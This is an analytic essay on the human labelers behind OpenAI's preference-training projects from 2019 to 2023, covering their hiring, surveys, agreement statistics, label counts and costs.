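Labeling instructions could also have unintended effects. The InstructGPT researchers told labelers to reward outputs that admitted uncertainty, and suspected that this had taught the model to hedge. When asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. It then discussed the cannonball's size, weight and density before suggesting that the pumpkin might break. The researchers chose this example to illustrate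 the hedging and did not test whether the instructions had caused it.

### From Upwork to Surge AI

For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues began with 10 freelancers from Upwork, who provided about 25% of the data. They then collected about 75% from 46 people through Surge AI, a data-labeling company.

Five of the 56 contractors produced about half the data, an average of about 10% each. A model trained on this data would have learned a good deal from those five people's tastes, and losing one of them could have slowed the project noticeably.

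OpenAI hired in the same order that year for another dataset, GSM8K, which contains 8,500 grade school math problems with written solutions. According to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), the company hired freelancers on Upwork to write the first thousand problems and then worked with Surge to produce the rest.

These contractors wrote problems rather than labeling preferences, and their work was easier to check because the problems had known right answers, unlike preference labels. They could start from questions generated by GPT-3 or invent their own. The researchers used software to measure how similar the problems were, so they could alert writers who were reusing a template. They then had other contractors solve every problem again, and fixed or discarded any whose answers differed. In a further check of a smaller set, contractors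 still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems.

In both papers, the researchers say they brought in Surge because they needed more data, but they do not explain why they began with Upwork. A likely reason is that a task is easier to revise while only a few people are doing it and the researchers can talk to each of them. The papers came out two months apart and share six authors, so the two cases are not independent evidence of a company-wide practice. The 2020 summarization project and InstructGPT also used both Upwork and vendors, but the researchers did not say which came first.

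Some research teams began training labelers themselves even when they used a vendor. Nakano and colleagues gave contractors a video and detailed written instructions, gave candidates a paid trial of a few hours, and checked their work by hand. They also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and had every labeler do the same ones.

The researchers needed capable contractors because the tasks were long. A demonstration, in which the contractor searched the web and wrote an answer with references, took about 15 minutes on average, and a comparison took about 10. Most contractors had at least an undergraduate degree. Conventional labeling tasks are quick and repeatable, but the researchers did not see a straightforward way to break theirs into much simpler pieces.

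In the full procedure for a comparison, labelers first read the question and could flag it if it made no sense or should not be answered. They then read the first answer, rated how trustworthy its sources were and marked how well the references supported each claim. After doing the same for the second answer, they compared the two on several qualities and gave an overall verdict. They only had to decide whether a claim was common knowledge or had a reliable reference behind it. They did not have to research the facts independently, which would have been difficult and subjective.

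For most of the project, the researchers required all these steps in only 10% of comparisons. In the rest, labelers could skip everything except the overall verdict. Towards the end, the researchers removed the option to flag a question because they felt people were overusing it. They also made some of the other ratings compulsory.

Nakano and colleagues used only the overall verdicts for training. They tried teaching the reward model to predict some of the other ratings too, but this did not make it significantly more accurate. This is weak evidence against an idea OpenAI's researchers raised in 2019, that labelers could provide better data by describing what was wrong with an output. The steps may still have helped labelers reach more careful verdicts, but Nakano and colleagues did not compare verdicts made with and without them.

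For one evaluation, which compared WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit, the researchers hired new contractors without this training. They worried that their detailed criteria might not match what ordinary readers cared about, so they gave the contractors only short instructions to judge which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow and which would be more useful to the person who had asked the question.

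### Pay, backgrounds and job satisfaction

OpenAI paid the labelers on the summarization, book and WebGPT projects by the hour, but the papers do not give the rate. Two of the projects included voluntary, anonymous surveys about who the labelers were. In the 2020 survey, OpenAI told labelers that their answers would not affect hiring or firing.

The papers report the answers as percentages, and the counts in the table were calculated from those. The totals vary, apparently because some respondents didn't answer every question.

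| Answer | Summarization survey (21 people) | InstructGPT survey (19 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 13 of 21 | 8 of 18 |
| American | 9 of 20 | 3 of 18 |
| Filipino | 6 of 20 | 4 of 18 |
| Bangladeshi | 0 of 20 | 4 of 18 |
| University degree | 18 of 21 | 17 of 19 |

The groups are so small that a few people can change the results a lot, so the table is weak evidence of a general shift away from American labelers. Both groups were well educated. The InstructGPT labelers were also fairly young, with 14 of 19 under 35.

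Ouyang and colleagues described their labelers as coming mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. But only 7 of the 18 people who gave a nationality were American or Filipino, and others were from Bangladesh, which is in South Asia. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian category, and 10 of the 19 respondents chose "Southeast Asian", so some of the Bangladeshi labelers may have picked it as the closest option.

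Labelers' backgrounds could influence what a model presents as normal, although the effect is hard to isolate. Nakano and colleagues collected 64 answers to the question "What does a wedding look like?" from a version of WebGPT trained only on demonstrations. Twenty contained the word "America" or "American", and four focused on another named culture. The researchers thought their own viewpoints and those of the contractors might have contributed, along with the model's pretraining data and the contents of the web.

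All 19 respondents to the InstructGPT survey said that the instructions were clear and that they were glad they had done the work, and 18 found it enjoyable and engaging. Seventeen thought the pay was fair, and the other two were neutral. Six found the task repetitive, seven did not and six were neutral. Some labelers added that they appreciated how helpful and communicative the researchers had been.

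Nakano and colleagues asked WebGPT contractors the same five questions in three surveys, one on demonstrations and two on comparisons. The vast majority enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, but a significant minority found the work repetitive. Each question received 41 responses across the three surveys, from fewer than 41 people because some contractors answered more than one survey.

These answers came mostly from people who had stayed. The WebGPT surveys went only to contractors who had completed at least 32 tasks, which at the average pace meant more than five hours of comparisons or eight hours of demonstrations. The InstructGPT respondents were about half of a team that had already passed a demanding test. People who had left because of the pay or the work were unlikely to be among the respondents. Some respondents may also have hesitated to criticize the company that was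 giving them work, even on anonymous forms.

The WebGPT questionnaire asked contractors whether they had come up with any shortcuts to do the task more quickly and, if so, what they were. That question would have been useful in 2019. Nakano and colleagues published it but not the replies.

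## Measuring whether labelers and researchers agreed

OpenAI's researchers judged their labelers' work mainly by how often the labelers agreed with them. Labelers agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other in 2019, but about as often in 2020. The rates from the two years need to be adjusted before they can be compared, because they depend on how many outputs people chose from, how the researchers counted ties and how close the outputs were in quality.

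### Agreement beyond chance

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people, judging independently, choose the same output. If they match on 150 of 200 comparisons, the rate is 75%. Some matches happen by chance, since two people guessing at random would agree half the time with two outputs and a quarter of the time with four. A rate of 44% is therefore worse than guessing with two outputs but much better than guessing with four.

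A standard correction measures how far people got from guessing towards perfect agreement:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. A rate of 75% gives 0.50 with two outputs and 0.67 with four.

Cohen's kappa, a widely used statistic, applies the same formula but estimates chance agreement from how often each person gave each answer. This matters when one answer is much more common than the others. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how language models use what they remember about a person's preferences, two annotators checked whether pairs of test items met a requirement. One accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Kappa was still 0, because someone who accepted every pair without reading it would have agreed with the second annotator just as often. On another question, they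 agreed 97.75% of the time, slightly less than the 97.77% expected by chance.

Preference labels rarely have this problem. If the outputs appear in random order, nobody can match a colleague by always choosing the first one, so 25% is a fair baseline for agreement with four outputs and 50% with two.

### The gap in 2019

After the labeling was finished, Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement on two tasks, writing in a cheerful style and summarizing Reddit posts. They sampled 100 queries that five Scale AI labelers had already answered, and two of the researchers labeled each one. Labelers and researchers both chose the best of four outputs.

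| Who chose | Cheerful style | Corrected for chance | Reddit summaries | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 0.49 | 61% | 0.48 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 0.25 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Two labelers | 38% | 0.17 | 46% | 0.28 |

The margin of error is 5 percentage points in the first two rows and 2 points in the last. For a researcher and a labeler judging Reddit summaries, correcting for chance agreement gives (0.38 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.17. This means their agreement was about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect, compared with almost halfway for two researchers.

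These percentages come from the paper's appendix and differ from those in the main text. In the main text, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that researchers agreed with Scale's labelers 38% of the time on the style task and 46% on Reddit summaries, but the appendix gives those figures for agreement between two labelers. They appear to have quoted the wrong row. That row's smaller margin of error supports this explanation, because Scale had repeated answers from labelers for far more queries than the researchers had time to label. If the main text is right, the corrected figure for Reddit summaries rises from 0.17 to 0.28, still well below the researchers' 0.48.

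On Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with each other 8 points more often than they agreed with researchers. They may have shared a standard that the researchers did not, although the difference is not much larger than the margins of error. Labelers' preference for copied sentences probably explains little of the difference, because all 100 queries came from the starting model, which seldom copied. For the same reason, this check, like Scale's benchmarks, could reveal little about that preference.

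### The gap closes in 2020

The labelers on the next project chose between two summaries, so random guessing would have produced 50% agreement. Stiennon and colleagues based their main agreement figures on summaries from a small model trained only to imitate people, because the researchers had labeled more of those than of any other kind.

| Who chose | Which comparisons | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
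|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler and researcher | Summaries from the small imitation model | 77% ± 2% | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | The same | 73% ± 4% | 0.46 |
| Labeler and researcher | Estimate for the whole training set | 73% ± 3% | 0.46 |
| Two labelers | Training set | 72% | 0.44 |
| Two labelers | Summaries from the final large policy | 60% ± 6% | 0.21 |

The labelers' apparent lead over the researchers in the first two rows is smaller than the uncertainty in the difference, so it's safer to conclude that researchers agreed with labelers about as often as with each other. The estimate for the whole training set is probably a better guide to the labels OpenAI used than the more favorable 77%.

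Stiennon and colleagues also computed how often simple rules would have matched the researchers' choices. Always choosing the summary that copied more of the post's wording would have matched 62% of the time, and always choosing the longer one about 56%. A labeler using these rules could therefore have scored above the 50% expected from guessing without reading carefully, but could not have reached 77%.

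Agreement also depended on the items. It ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same trained policy, and the easiest were between an imitation model's summary and one written by the post's author. The last row of the table suggests that as the policy improves, its outputs become harder to tell apart and each label carries less information. A project may therefore need more labels in later rounds, just as the remaining gains get smaller. However, the 60% figure is based on few repeated comparisons.

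Researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing comparisons with each other. Some of their initial disagreement must have come from oversights or different readings of the task, which discussion could resolve. Agreement also rose after discussion in *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well reward models judge long research reports, from 63% of items to about 85%. The researchers discarded the items on which people couldn't reach a consensus. In both projects, people may also have given way to a more confident colleague, so the figures after discussion don't measure independent judgments.

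### Comparing the two years

Chance-corrected agreement between labelers and researchers on Reddit summaries rose from 0.17 when they chose the best of four summaries to 0.54 when they chose between two. The correction does not make the tasks equivalent, because choosing the best of four is harder even for people with identical opinions.

Suppose two of four summaries are equally good and the other two are equally poor. Two careful judges, each choosing the best of the four, pick at random between the good ones. They match half the time, for a corrected score of 0.33. If the same judges instead compare the summaries in pairs, four of the six possible pairs contain one good and one poor summary, and the judges always agree on those. On the other two pairs they agree half the time. Their overall agreement rate is 5/6, or 83%, for a corrected score of 0.67, which is double the earlier score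 even though their preferences have not changed.

The studies also handled ties differently. In 2019, labelers had to choose an output even when two seemed equally good. In 2020, the researchers left out any comparison on which either person was indifferent, which removed many of the difficult choices. The summaries came from different models too.

A better comparison measures labelers against the researchers from the same year, since both groups used the same format. After correction, agreement among researchers barely changed, from 0.48 in 2019 to 0.46 in 2020, and six people are authors of both papers. Labeler-researcher agreement was about a third of that level in 2019 and matched it in 2020. So the improvement is probably real, even if the raw scores exaggerate or understate its size.

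### Three votes instead of one

If single labels are unreliable, one remedy is to collect several for each comparison and take a majority vote. Suppose three labelers each match the researchers' choice 72% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority matches when all three do or when exactly two do:

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 0.373 + 0.435 = 0.81

Stiennon and colleagues had enough repeated labels to test this on part of the training data. Taking the most common answer from three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, about half the predicted gain.

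The researchers' own inconsistency could account for most of the shortfall. The calculation treats a researcher's choice as the right answer, but two researchers agreed only 73% of the time. Suppose instead that each comparison has one right answer, the one the researchers would settle on if they thought about it long enough, and that each researcher picks it independently with the same probability. That probability would have to be 83.9% for two researchers to agree 73% of the time. A labeler who matches a researcher 72% of the time would then pick the right answer 82.4% of the time. A majority of three such labelers would be right 91.8% of the time, but would match one researcher's choice only 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%, because the researcher would be wrong 16% of the time. Even a flawless panel would match a single researcher only 84% of the time.

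Another possible cause is that labelers find the same comparisons hard. In an extreme case, they might always match the researchers on 44% of comparisons and guess on the other 56%. Each labeler would still agree with the researchers 72% of the time, but so would a majority vote of three, because combining random guesses does not make them more accurate. Labelers may also share habits, such as favoring longer summaries, which a vote would reinforce. Too few figures have been published to distinguish between these explanations.

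OpenAI mostly did not have several labelers vote on the same comparison. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT because of the cost. A team that can collect 30,000 labels can have 30,000 comparisons labeled once or 10,000 labeled three times.

Fitting a reward model combines labelers' judgments somewhat as a vote does, since the model has to find a pattern that fits thousands of labels at once. On summaries from the small imitation model, the larger reward model matched the researchers 78% of the time, about as often as an individual labeler did, although it had learned mostly from single labels. Panels of three or more labelers did better, at 84%.

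### Dropping the weaker labels

Labelers in the 2020 project rated their confidence in their labels. Stiennon and colleagues used these ratings to find a confidence cutoff for each labeler, above which they expected the labeler's labels to match the researchers' 80% of the time on average. They used the labels above these cutoffs as a cleaner test set for choosing between reward models.

Cleaning the training data by removing labels below the cutoffs made the reward model less accurate, even though those labels were less useful for training than the ones above the cutoffs. Dropping the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

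This makes sense because random mistakes partly cancel. If 1,000 doubtful labels are right 60% of the time, 600 push the reward model in the right direction and 400 in the wrong one, leaving a net push from 200 labels that the researchers would lose by discarding the batch. Mistakes that labelers share do not cancel, as the copied summaries of 2019 had shown. OpenAI had also dismissed its weakest workers by then, so the experiment only tested whether to drop the weaker members of a fairly good team.

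The strength of a stated preference may be a weak guide to its reliability. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from Nvidia in which several annotators rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. The researchers set aside one annotator's judgment and used the others' ratings to predict it. Strong ratings predicted it correctly only 3.65 percentage points more often than weak ones. The researchers also checked the combined label against the judgments used to produce it. Agreement was 100% at every strength except a tie, but they discounted this result as circular.

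### InstructGPT's unscreened labelers

The InstructGPT screening test selected labelers partly for agreeing with the researchers. Labelers who passed it agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (95% confidence interval ±1.5 points), compared with 77.3% (±1.3 points) for a separate, unscreened group. Given these intervals, sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference.

The test measured agreement with researchers, while these rates measure agreement among labelers, so they don't show that the test made things worse, even though they seem to. Labelers can agree with each other because they all use the same shortcut. Ouyang and colleagues did not publish either group's rate of agreement with researchers after hiring, which would be the most useful figure here.

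The InstructGPT paper also does not state whether the two groups judged the same outputs. The unscreened labelers worked only on evaluations, which compared models as different as GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The screened team also labeled training data, where most of the outputs came from similar models and were probably harder to tell apart. In the 2020 project, harder comparisons and less proficient labelers together changed agreement by as much as 20 points, so a gap of 5 points could easily come from the choice of outputs.

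Screening also tested how candidates handled sensitive content, but agreement averaged over all prompts is a poor measure of that skill because only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained such content. If screening had raised agreement on those prompts by 20 points and left the rest unchanged, the overall rate would have risen by 1.4 points. A team chosen partly for its knowledge of different groups might also disagree more.

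In another experiment, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups. They trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The models correctly predicted the choices of labelers in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out labelers 69.6% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the models' advantage over guessing was about an eighth smaller for the left-out labelers. Most of what the models had learned was therefore common to the team.

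This experiment can be confused with the one on unscreened labelers because Ouyang and colleagues called both groups "held-out". It apparently used only people who had produced training data, so it tested how much a reward model depends on particular labelers and cannot show what screening achieved. In a related check, the unscreened labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened team did, so the model had not merely learned its own labelers' tastes.

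Nobody published a direct test of screening. Such a test would have required hiring some candidates who failed along with those who passed, giving everyone the same comparisons, and measuring each group's agreement with the researchers.

### Drift and the WebGPT checks

To check whether labelers' standards drifted, the 2020 project had them repeatedly compare human-written summaries with those of an imitation model, and it found no clear change. The check required little extra labeling because the comparisons also served as training data. About 20,000 of the labels used to train the final reward models were of this type. However, the check could miss some changes. The researchers replaced the imitation model several times, so a change in the model could have hidden a change in the labelers. Labelers could also have started to care more about coverage and less about accuracy without changing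 how often they preferred the human-written summary. The team also compared labelers with researchers again at intervals, which was a more direct check but took researchers' time.

The InstructGPT researchers would have wanted labelers' choices to change with each revision of the instructions, so steady standards were not the goal. Early labels followed older rules than later ones.

For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues reported final agreement rates of 74% between researchers and labelers and 73% between labelers. These look almost the same as the 2020 figures, but they counted ties differently, recording half an agreement when one person called two answers equally good and the other preferred one.

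Suppose two people judge 100 pairs of answers. On 20 pairs, only one person sees a tie. They agree on 64 of the other 80. Stiennon and colleagues would have left out the ties and reported 64/80, or 80%. Nakano and colleagues would have counted each tie as half a point and reported 74%. WebGPT's labelers may therefore have agreed more often than those on the summarization project, but we can't convert one rate into the other without knowing the number of ties.

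Each labeler in the WebGPT check spent almost 17 hours on about 100 shared comparisons, at about 10 minutes each. An agreement rate based on 100 comparisons is also uncertain by a few percentage points, however many people label them, because a different 100 might have been easier or harder.

### Whether agreement means quality

Recent researchers are more skeptical of agreement as a measure of quality. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed 10 people who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish reliability (a measurement gives the same result when repeated) from validity (it measures what it is supposed to). Agreement is evidence of reliability, but it does not establish validity. If annotators all misread an instruction in the same way, a team that looks only at agreement will count this as success.

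For OpenAI's projects, the objection applies less to agreement with researchers than to agreement among labelers. Labelers in the 2020 project were supposed to match the researchers' judgment. But Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that this would not be appropriate for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave. Once InstructGPT had to handle political questions and offensive requests, high agreement with the researchers could simply mean that OpenAI had hired people who thought like them.

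Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. Harvey and colleagues trace annotation problems to error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity, and argue that each needs a different remedy. More training may correct errors, but it could not have fixed the question about potential harm that the InstructGPT researchers dropped as too speculative. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that when people disagree because they want different things from a model, combining their answers means deciding whose view the model will learn, and a majority vote can leave out smaller groups.

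In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether some labels express a preference at all. They draw on survey research from the 1960s in which people answered the same political questions months apart and often gave unrelated answers. They argue that labelers may likewise invent an opinion because the task demands one. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that leaving out the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

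This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2020 finding that dropping weaker labelers didn't help, because the two studies measured different things. Stiennon and colleagues tested whether a reward model became more accurate, while Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether the labels changed, and a changed label may not be a better one. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people often have stable preferences when one output is clearly better, which fits many comparisons of summaries better than judgments about harm.

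They recommend giving people the same item again in a later session. OpenAI's published rates measure only agreement between different people, so they don't show whether labelers who disagreed held firm views or would have changed their own answers a week later. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would still pass a repeat test, even if the researchers meant something else.

Two tests that would be simpler than measuring agreement are hard to apply. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that preference data often has no correct answers to check labels against, and the effect of label quality on a finished model is difficult to measure.

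Stiennon and colleagues ran an experiment on edited summaries that did not depend on the researchers' preferences. Some labelers made small changes to improve existing summaries. Other labelers then compared the versions without knowing which was edited, and chose the edited one about 85% of the time, well above their usual agreement rate. The result did still depend on the editor's idea of an improvement. Labelers chose the edited version 89% of the time when the edit had lengthened the summary and 76% when it had shortened it. Adding a missing fact may be an easier improvement to notice than cutting a needless one, or labelers may simply have liked longer summaries.

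## How many labels were collected and by how many people

OpenAI trained each of its main preference models on at most tens of thousands of human judgments, which came from a few dozen people on the projects with known staffing. The published totals are hard to compare because one judgment could be a choice between two outputs, a choice among four, or a ranking of up to nine. By the end of 2022 OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors, but nobody has published how many of them compared model outputs.

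### Choices among four in 2019

In the 2019 project, a label was one person's choice of the best of four outputs. Each label therefore implies three pairwise comparisons, between the chosen output and each of the others, but doesn't show how the labeler would have ranked the other three. The 5,000 labels that sufficed for each writing style amount to 15,000 comparisons, and the 60,000 used for each main summarization model amount to 180,000. Some of these comparisons are repeats, because several labelers answered the same query.

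Ziegler and colleagues got good results in the cheerful style with as few as 2,500 labels. A model trained on 2,500 labels for the descriptive style did poorly, which they attributed to chance variation in reinforcement learning. They also ran a simulation that replaced the labelers with a program that measured how positive a text was. With 20,000 to 60,000 of the program's choices, they could train a policy to score nearly as well as one trained directly on the program's scores.

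In 2019, OpenAI bought 120,000 labels for its two main summarization models alone, almost twice as many as the following year's summarization project used.

The full total was probably higher still. For each kind of text, Ziegler and colleagues reported on five models trained with human labels: one with 15,000, one with 30,000 and three with 60,000. If the ten models shared no labels, they used 450,000 in total. The figure would be lower if some of them shared judgments of the starting model's outputs, which is possible, and higher if there were unreported experiments.

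### Pairs in 2020

In the 2020 summarization project, a label was a choice between two summaries. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 of these comparisons. They trained reward models at four stages, each time on all the labels collected by then, and published the number of comparisons for each combination of summary sources. The totals below are the sums of those numbers.

| Stage | Comparisons so far | New comparisons | New comparisons that included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning |
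|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,790 | 10,790 | None |
| 2 | 41,914 | 31,124 | None |
| 3 | 47,145 | 5,231 | 50% |
| 4 | 64,709 | 17,564 | 69% |

The last total is 123 (0.2%) below the 64,832 that Stiennon and colleagues reported, and they did not explain the difference. They also said that one of their earlier reward models was trained on approximately 75% as much data as the final one. The third stage had 73% as much, so the sums appear to be right.

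Between the first and second stages, labelers made almost half of all the comparisons. Most of these compared a human-written summary with one from an imitation model, or two summaries from the same imitation model. The researchers needed only a model trained on existing Reddit summaries to produce these pairs, so labelers had completed about 65% of the final dataset before they judged anything written by a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

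In the last stage, by contrast, both summaries came from the same trained policy in 8,665 of the 17,564 new comparisons (49%). Labelers and researchers agreed least often on comparisons of this kind.

Stiennon and colleagues thanked 36 labelers by name. If those were all the people who worked on the training data, they averaged about 1,800 comparisons each. The work was probably split unevenly, as it was for WebGPT.

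### Demonstrations and rankings for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues reported the size of the InstructGPT dataset in prompts rather than individual labels. They trained on 12,725 prompts with demonstrations and 33,207 with ranked outputs, and set aside another 1,653 with demonstrations and 17,887 with ranked outputs to check the models. A further 31,144 prompts for reinforcement learning needed no human labels because the reward model scored the outputs.

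The number of demonstrations is larger than the number of separate tasks that labelers thought up. Labelers wrote 89% of the demonstration prompts themselves, often as one instruction with several examples. If a labeler wrote "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and added five tweets with the correct answers, the researchers could turn this into five training items. In each item, the model had to supply the answer for one tweet, with the other four tweets and their answers included in the prompt as examples.

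Many of the demonstrations were also very short. Half of the answers to prompts written by labelers were 18 tokens or fewer, compared with 39 for customers' prompts. All the answers, including those set aside for checking, totaled about 620,000 tokens.

The count of ranked prompts has the opposite problem, because a ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. (Each output forms a pair with K − 1 others, and multiplying K by K − 1 counts every pair twice.) The total therefore depends heavily on K:

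| Outputs ranked (K) | Pairs per prompt | Pairs if all 33,207 prompts had K outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 199,242 |
| 5 | 10 | 332,070 |
| 7 | 21 | 697,347 |
| 9 | 36 | 1,195,452 |

Ouyang and colleagues did not publish the average number of outputs per prompt. They wrote that the ranked pairs outnumbered the prompts by an order of magnitude, which would fit an average of about five or six outputs. They also dropped pairs that labelers marked as ties, so they trained on fewer pairs than the outputs could form.

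These pairs give less information than the same number of separate comparisons. A labeler who ranks A above B, B above C and C above D has made three decisions between neighbors, and the other three pairs follow from them. For nine outputs, eight such decisions settle all 36 pairs. Separate comparisons can also contradict each other, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Such a contradiction, which a ranking cannot contain, would show that the choices were close or the labeler careless.

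Mistakes in a ranking also affect many pairs at once. If a customer asks for a summary suitable for a second-grade student and the labeler overlooks "second-grade", they may rank the most detailed summaries first, making many of the pairs wrong in the same direction. If different people had judged each pair, most of them would probably have noticed the grade level.

Ouyang and colleagues used rankings to speed up collection, but the labelers still had to read and rate every output. The training and validation sets contained 51,094 prompts with four to nine outputs each, or between 204,000 and 460,000 outputs in total. For a team of 40, that would be roughly 5,000 to 11,500 per person.

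The next table puts the projects' training labels side by side.

| Project | What one label was | Labels | Pairs implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style, 2019 | Best of four continuations | 5,000 for each style | 15,000 |
| Summarization, 2019 | Best of four summaries | 60,000 for each kind of text | 180,000 |
| Summarization, 2020 | Better of two summaries | 64,832 | 64,832 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Ranking of four to nine outputs | 33,207 | 199,000 to 1.2 million, before dropping ties |

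The 2020 project produced much better summaries than the 2019 Reddit model with about a third as many pairs, so the number of pairs is a poor guide to a dataset's value. The 2020 project also had larger language models and labelers who agreed with the researchers far more often, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one change.

### What more labels bought

The four stages of the 2020 project can't show the value of extra labels either, because the researchers also cleaned the data and improved their training settings as they went. Stiennon and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment in which they trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. They measured how often each model predicted the labelers' choices on comparisons it had not seen.

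Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8.

Each further gain of 1.1 points therefore requires twice as many new labels as the one before. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 16,000 takes 8,000 new labels, and going from 32,000 to 64,000 takes 32,000. If the trend continued, the next 1.1 points would take another 64,000, about as many as the whole project had collected. To match the effect of doubling the model's size, the researchers would have needed about 3.1 times as many labels, since 2 raised to the power 1.8/1.1 is about 3.1.

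The room for improvement was also shrinking, because the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single person. More labels of the same kind could not have taught it to predict choices that people made more or less at random.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues found that a 175-billion-parameter reward model was less stable to train and would have greatly increased the computing needed for reinforcement learning.

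The 2019 results are harder to interpret. On Reddit posts, the average ROUGE score rose from 10.1 with 15,000 labels to 11.0 with 30,000 and 11.2 with 60,000, and labelers preferred the 60,000-label model to the 15,000-label one 79% of the time. On news articles, the scores for the same label counts were 29.6, 27.0 and 28.7. The 15,000-label model scored highest, and labelers preferred it to the 60,000-label model by 53% to 47%.

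Ziegler and colleagues reported that more data significantly improved results on both kinds of text, but acknowledged that the human evaluations were less clear. Their figures for news don't support this claim. Results varied so much between training runs that one run with each amount of data was probably not enough to measure the effect.

None of these experiments measured the value of labels for a general assistant. Training a model to write in a cheerful style took a few thousand labels, while Reddit summaries still benefited from tens of thousands, so the number needed depends on the task. InstructGPT had to handle requests as different as writing rap lyrics and extracting course titles from a table, and labels on one kind of request may do little to improve a reward model's scoring of another.

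### Hours and money

OpenAI has published very little about what the labels cost. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their training set took "thousands of labeler hours" and was expensive compared with earlier work, but they didn't give the exact number of hours or the wage.

If "thousands" of hours means 2,000 to 9,000, each of the 64,832 comparisons took between about two and eight minutes. That is plausible for reading a post and two summaries, especially when labelers also had to write down how they interpreted each summary. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the labor would have cost between $40,000 and $180,000. The actual wage could have been much higher or lower, and the estimate leaves out vendors' fees and the researchers' salaries.

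The cost of labeling limited the research. A fair test of the method would have had labelers spend the same amount of time writing good summaries, trained a model to imitate them, and compared it with the model trained on comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues called this "prohibitively expensive" and did not do it. Their experiments therefore show that a model trained on comparisons beat one trained on summaries taken from Reddit, but not how it would have performed against one trained on summaries by well-paid, carefully supervised writers. Their limited labeler budget for evaluation was also one reason they compared their policies mainly with their own models.

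Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy also took about 320 GPU-days of computing, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days, or 7,680 hours. The project thus used about as many GPU-hours as labeler hours, though an hour of each may not have cost the same.

Training the largest InstructGPT model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing, and training it with reinforcement learning took 60. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of work at a million billion operations per second.) Together, these steps took less than 2% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the total cost, including data collection and experimental runs, was a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3. They did not report the cost of labeling separately, but it was high enough that most comparisons got only one label.

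### A thousand contractors by early 2023

The InstructGPT team of about 40 was much smaller than the workforce OpenAI was assembling when it released ChatGPT. According to Semafor's *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* (2023), the company took on roughly 1,000 remote contractors in the six months to late January 2023, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently put its staff at 375, apparently without counting contractors, so the new contractors alone would have outnumbered employees by more than two to one.

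This figure comes from unnamed people familiar with the hiring, and OpenAI declined to comment. It counts the people hired, not how many were working at any one time or how many hours they worked. About two of the six months came after ChatGPT's release, so some of these people could not have worked on the original version.

About 60% of the contractors, or 600 people, did what Semafor called data labeling, which it defined broadly as creating sets of images, audio clips and other information for training AI systems. Some of the 600 may have compared chatbot answers, but the definition is too broad to count them all as preference labelers.

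The other 40%, or about 400, were programmers who produced examples of software work. A developer in South America said he took an unpaid five-hour test for the job, in which he had to explain in written English how he would approach a coding problem and then write the solution. If he found a bug, he had to describe the problem and how to correct it, not just fix it. If the job resembled the test, these programmers were mainly writing demonstrations.

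Business Insider reported in 2023 that hundreds of contractors from one vendor, Invisible Technologies of San Francisco, were working with OpenAI as "advanced AI data trainers" to improve the models' abilities in areas such as creative writing and coding. Invisible had laid off 31 of its contractors by 16 March. Semafor's 1,000 may already include these people, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

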